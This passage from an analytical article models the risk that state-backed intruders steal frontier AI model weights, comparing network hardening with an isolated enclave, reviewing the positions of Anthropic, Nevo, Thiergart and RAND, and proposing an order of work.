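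If the developer only hardens, the chance that the network is clean after the eviction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The chance of a loss over two years is then

1 − 0.8 × e^(−0.2) = 34.5%

If an enclave is ready on the first day and the developer uses it for all its valuable weights, the enclave starts clean with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.925, and the chance of a loss is

1 − 0.925 × e^(−0.06) = 12.9%

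If the enclave opens a year late, the weights spend the first year on the old network and the second in the enclave. With an eviction at the start, the chance of a loss is 1 − 0.8 × e^(−0.1) × e^(−0.03), or 29.8%. Without one, the 0.8 becomes 0.5 and the chance rises to 56.1%. Neither calculation includes carry-over, because in this model an intruder on the old network during the first year already counts as a theft of the weights.

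| Plan | Chance of a loss in two years |
|---|---|
| Enclave ready at the start | 12.9% |
| Enclave a year late, old network hardened meanwhile | 29.8% |
| Hardening alone | 34.5% |
| Enclave a year late, old network left alone | 56.1% |

A one-year delay removes most of the enclave's advantage. Hardening the existing network during the wait lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, and finishing the enclave a year late lowers it by only about five more. A developer that neglected its old network while waiting for the enclave would do worse than one that hardened its network and never built an enclave.

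The result changes if the developer holds its most valuable model back until the enclave opens. Then the first year doesn't count against that model, because its weights don't exist yet, and the old network matters only as a source of carry-over. After a hardened first year, the chance that an intruder is on the old network is 27.6%. Allowing for carry-over and one year of new break-ins, the chance of a loss is

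1 − (1 − 0.276 × 0.15) × e^(−0.03) = 7.0%

Without the hardening, the figure would be 10.9%. If the developer had trained the same model on the hardened old network in the second year, the figure would again be 34.5%, because an intruder from the first year would still be there. With these numbers, a late enclave helps a great deal if the model waits for it, but very little otherwise. Waiting delays the model by up to a year.

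### Which inputs matter

In the next table, one input changes at a time. In the last column, the enclave opens a year late, the old network is hardened in the meantime, and the weights are in use from the start.

| Change | Hardening alone | Enclave at the start | Enclave a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 12.9% | 29.8% |
| No intruder now | 18.1% | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| Eviction succeeds 30% of the time | 46.8% | 12.9% | 42.9% |
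| Eviction succeeds 90% of the time | 22.2% | 12.9% | 16.6% |
| Carry-over of 40% | 34.5% | 24.7% | 29.8% |
| Old network's break-in rate is 0.30 | 56.1% | 12.9% | 42.5% |
| Enclave's break-in rate is 0.10 | 34.5% | 24.3% | 34.5% |

A developer that is sure its network is clean still has a reason to build an enclave, because an enclave is harder to break into later. Even with no chance that an intruder is already inside, an enclave ready at the start would beat hardening by 12 points, compared with 22 in the base case.

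With the other inputs unchanged, an enclave that is ready at the start loses its advantage over hardening once carry-over reaches about 0.61. Carry-over could easily be that high if staff log in to the enclave with office accounts or administrators bring their old laptops.

The model also assumes that building an enclave takes nothing away from hardening, which is doubtful if the same security engineers do both. Suppose the enclave opens a year late and the distraction lowers the developer's chance of evicting the intruder. If that chance falls from 60% to below about 49%, the developer would have been better off only hardening for those two years. This seems to be the strongest argument for hardening first, and its strength depends on how many good security engineers the developer has.

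Nobody can measure the three inputs that concern the intruder. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no intruder is present, the public cases don't yield an eviction rate, and there are almost no finished enclaves from which to estimate carry-over. A developer could get a lower bound on carry-over by planting harmless test files and accounts on its old network and seeing whether any turn up in the new one. Break-in rates are a little easier to estimate, because a developer can hire skilled attackers and see how often they get in, but a state service may be more skilled than anyone it can hire.

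Counting presence as theft understates the enclave's advantage. It is nearly right for a network with a fast connection to the outside, but it greatly overstates the risk for an enclave with an output cap, where a thief might need months or years to copy the weights. Treating the inputs as independent has the opposite effect, because an intruder who survives an eviction is probably better than average and more likely to get into the enclave too. If carry-over were 40% for such survivors and stayed at 15% for intruders who broke in later, the 7.0% above would become 11.8%, still well below 34.5%.

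### Who argues for which path

Thiergart and colleagues argue for preparing new facilities now, because a developer that hasn't started on buildings, chips and vetting by the time it needs them won't be able to buy them at any price. They aim to give developers the option of using such facilities, which protects nothing until a developer does so. The Task Force is working with leading developers on mock SL5 data centres, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the site of a training programme for AI safety researchers. A second page there, MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes the technology as needed within one to two years, which is sooner than the standard's own target.

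Anthropic chose to harden first. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its isolated-network study from mid-May to the end of September so that the people involved could help harden its existing systems faster, which it expected to bring more safety benefit. Early discussions had also left the company doubtful that it could make isolated networks work within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The calculation supports this choice if Anthropic was right about the timing and was short of engineers.

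But Anthropic's position had shifted by October. It had listed the controls that isolation would require, started adding them to its live systems, and looked into which system changes needed for an air gap had the longest lead times. It also plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. That would protect the models once they are moved there, but it doesn't settle how to protect them during training.

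In its account of its hardening, Anthropic doesn't mention searching for an intruder who was already there, but some of the measures would hamper one anyway. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights. An intruder with a stolen account may no longer be able to reach the weights with it, or may have no easy way to send them out.

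Nevo is the clearest advocate of doing both. His programme would audit and rewrite the software that companies already run while the government builds new sites. He argues that preparing these tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until a model warrants it. That is true of research and prototypes, but less so of a finished facility full of chips, which has to stand idle or stay isolated to remain uncompromised. He concedes that a company loses ground if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't, so he wants the government to lead. RAND's 2024 study similarly advises most developers to raise their security one level at a time, but says that sufficient security will require large investments "starting today" if AI improves quickly.

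A more pessimistic view is that no company can stop a state that makes the theft a top priority, and some experts hold limited versions of it. RAND's study, as quoted by SecurityWeek, describes protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers as "currently not feasible". Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such an operation. Both statements are about the present, and both come from people who think it is worth trying to change that. The stronger claim, that no defence could ever protect a file in constant use from a thousand specialists working for years, is hard to refute because nobody has tested a defence built for the purpose.

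Even if the strong claim is true, it doesn't settle the choice. A developer that stops a state's standard operations and loses only to a top-priority one has still forced the state to use one of its scarcest resources. Thiergart similarly said that the field was "probably about three years late" but could certainly make attacks a lot more expensive. The pessimists do show that a developer needs a plan for after a theft, whichever path it takes.

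### An order of work that combines them

Building an enclave takes longer than hardening the existing network but protects the next model better, so a developer that can afford both should start them at the same time and keep the two projects separate. The order below is a judgement based on the numbers above and the ways enclaves fail.

The developer starts with the foundations of the enclave, because flaws in them can't be fixed later. It picks perhaps five to ten people, gives them devices that have never joined the old network, and sets up a purchasing route that doesn't use office email. This takes weeks and costs little. The team then places the orders that take longest, for the site and the chips, and starts vetting the people who will work inside the enclave.

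Meanwhile a different group works on the old network, and neither group sees the other's plans. This second group starts with steps that are useful no matter who the intruder is, such as deleting spare copies of the weights, cutting off accounts' access to the remaining copies and blocking outbound traffic by default. These steps may alert the intruder, but that risk is probably worth taking when the main fear is one large theft. The group then maps the footholds it can find, evicts the intruder in one operation and resets every credential, including those with no sign of misuse.

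A developer should open the enclave before it is perfect, because accelerators able to resist a compromised host may not arrive until 2029 or later. It can use current chips and replace them when better ones exist. It should get the walls and shielding right at the start, since they are harder to add around a running cluster. The first model trained inside should be an inexpensive one, so that the developer can find out which files and tools people need while mistakes do little harm.

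The most important rule is that, before training starts, the developer decides which runs are likely to produce a model that would be a top-priority target for a state, and trains those only in the enclave. It has to rely on a forecast because test results come too late. If the enclave is late, the developer can delay the run, train a smaller model on the old network, or go ahead there and accept something like the 34.5% risk. It should write down in advance who makes that decision, since the pressure to go ahead will be strong and the security team will probably lose the argument if the question is left until then.

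A lab loses much less by waiting if its rivals wait too. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing AI development across the industry, and it has promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it hasn't. Its reasons concerned its models' behaviour and the speed of AI research, but such an agreement would also give developers time to finish buildings.

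After training, the developer has to decide what may leave the enclave. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights, and the article mentions researchers who recovered parts of an OpenAI model by querying it. A developer could keep its best model inside for research and sell access to a smaller one that it trained there and exported, though it would lose some revenue. Thiergart has asked whether a developer at SL5 could serve customers at all.

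The old network then needs its own permanent budget, which OPM never secured for its two environments. Most of the staff will still work on the old network, and most of their ideas will still be stored there. New intruders will keep arriving, and any of them might try to enter the enclave through the people and files that move between the two. The developer should therefore search the old network again before each large transfer into the enclave. If it finds an intruder, it should stop all transfers until it knows what that intruder could have reached.
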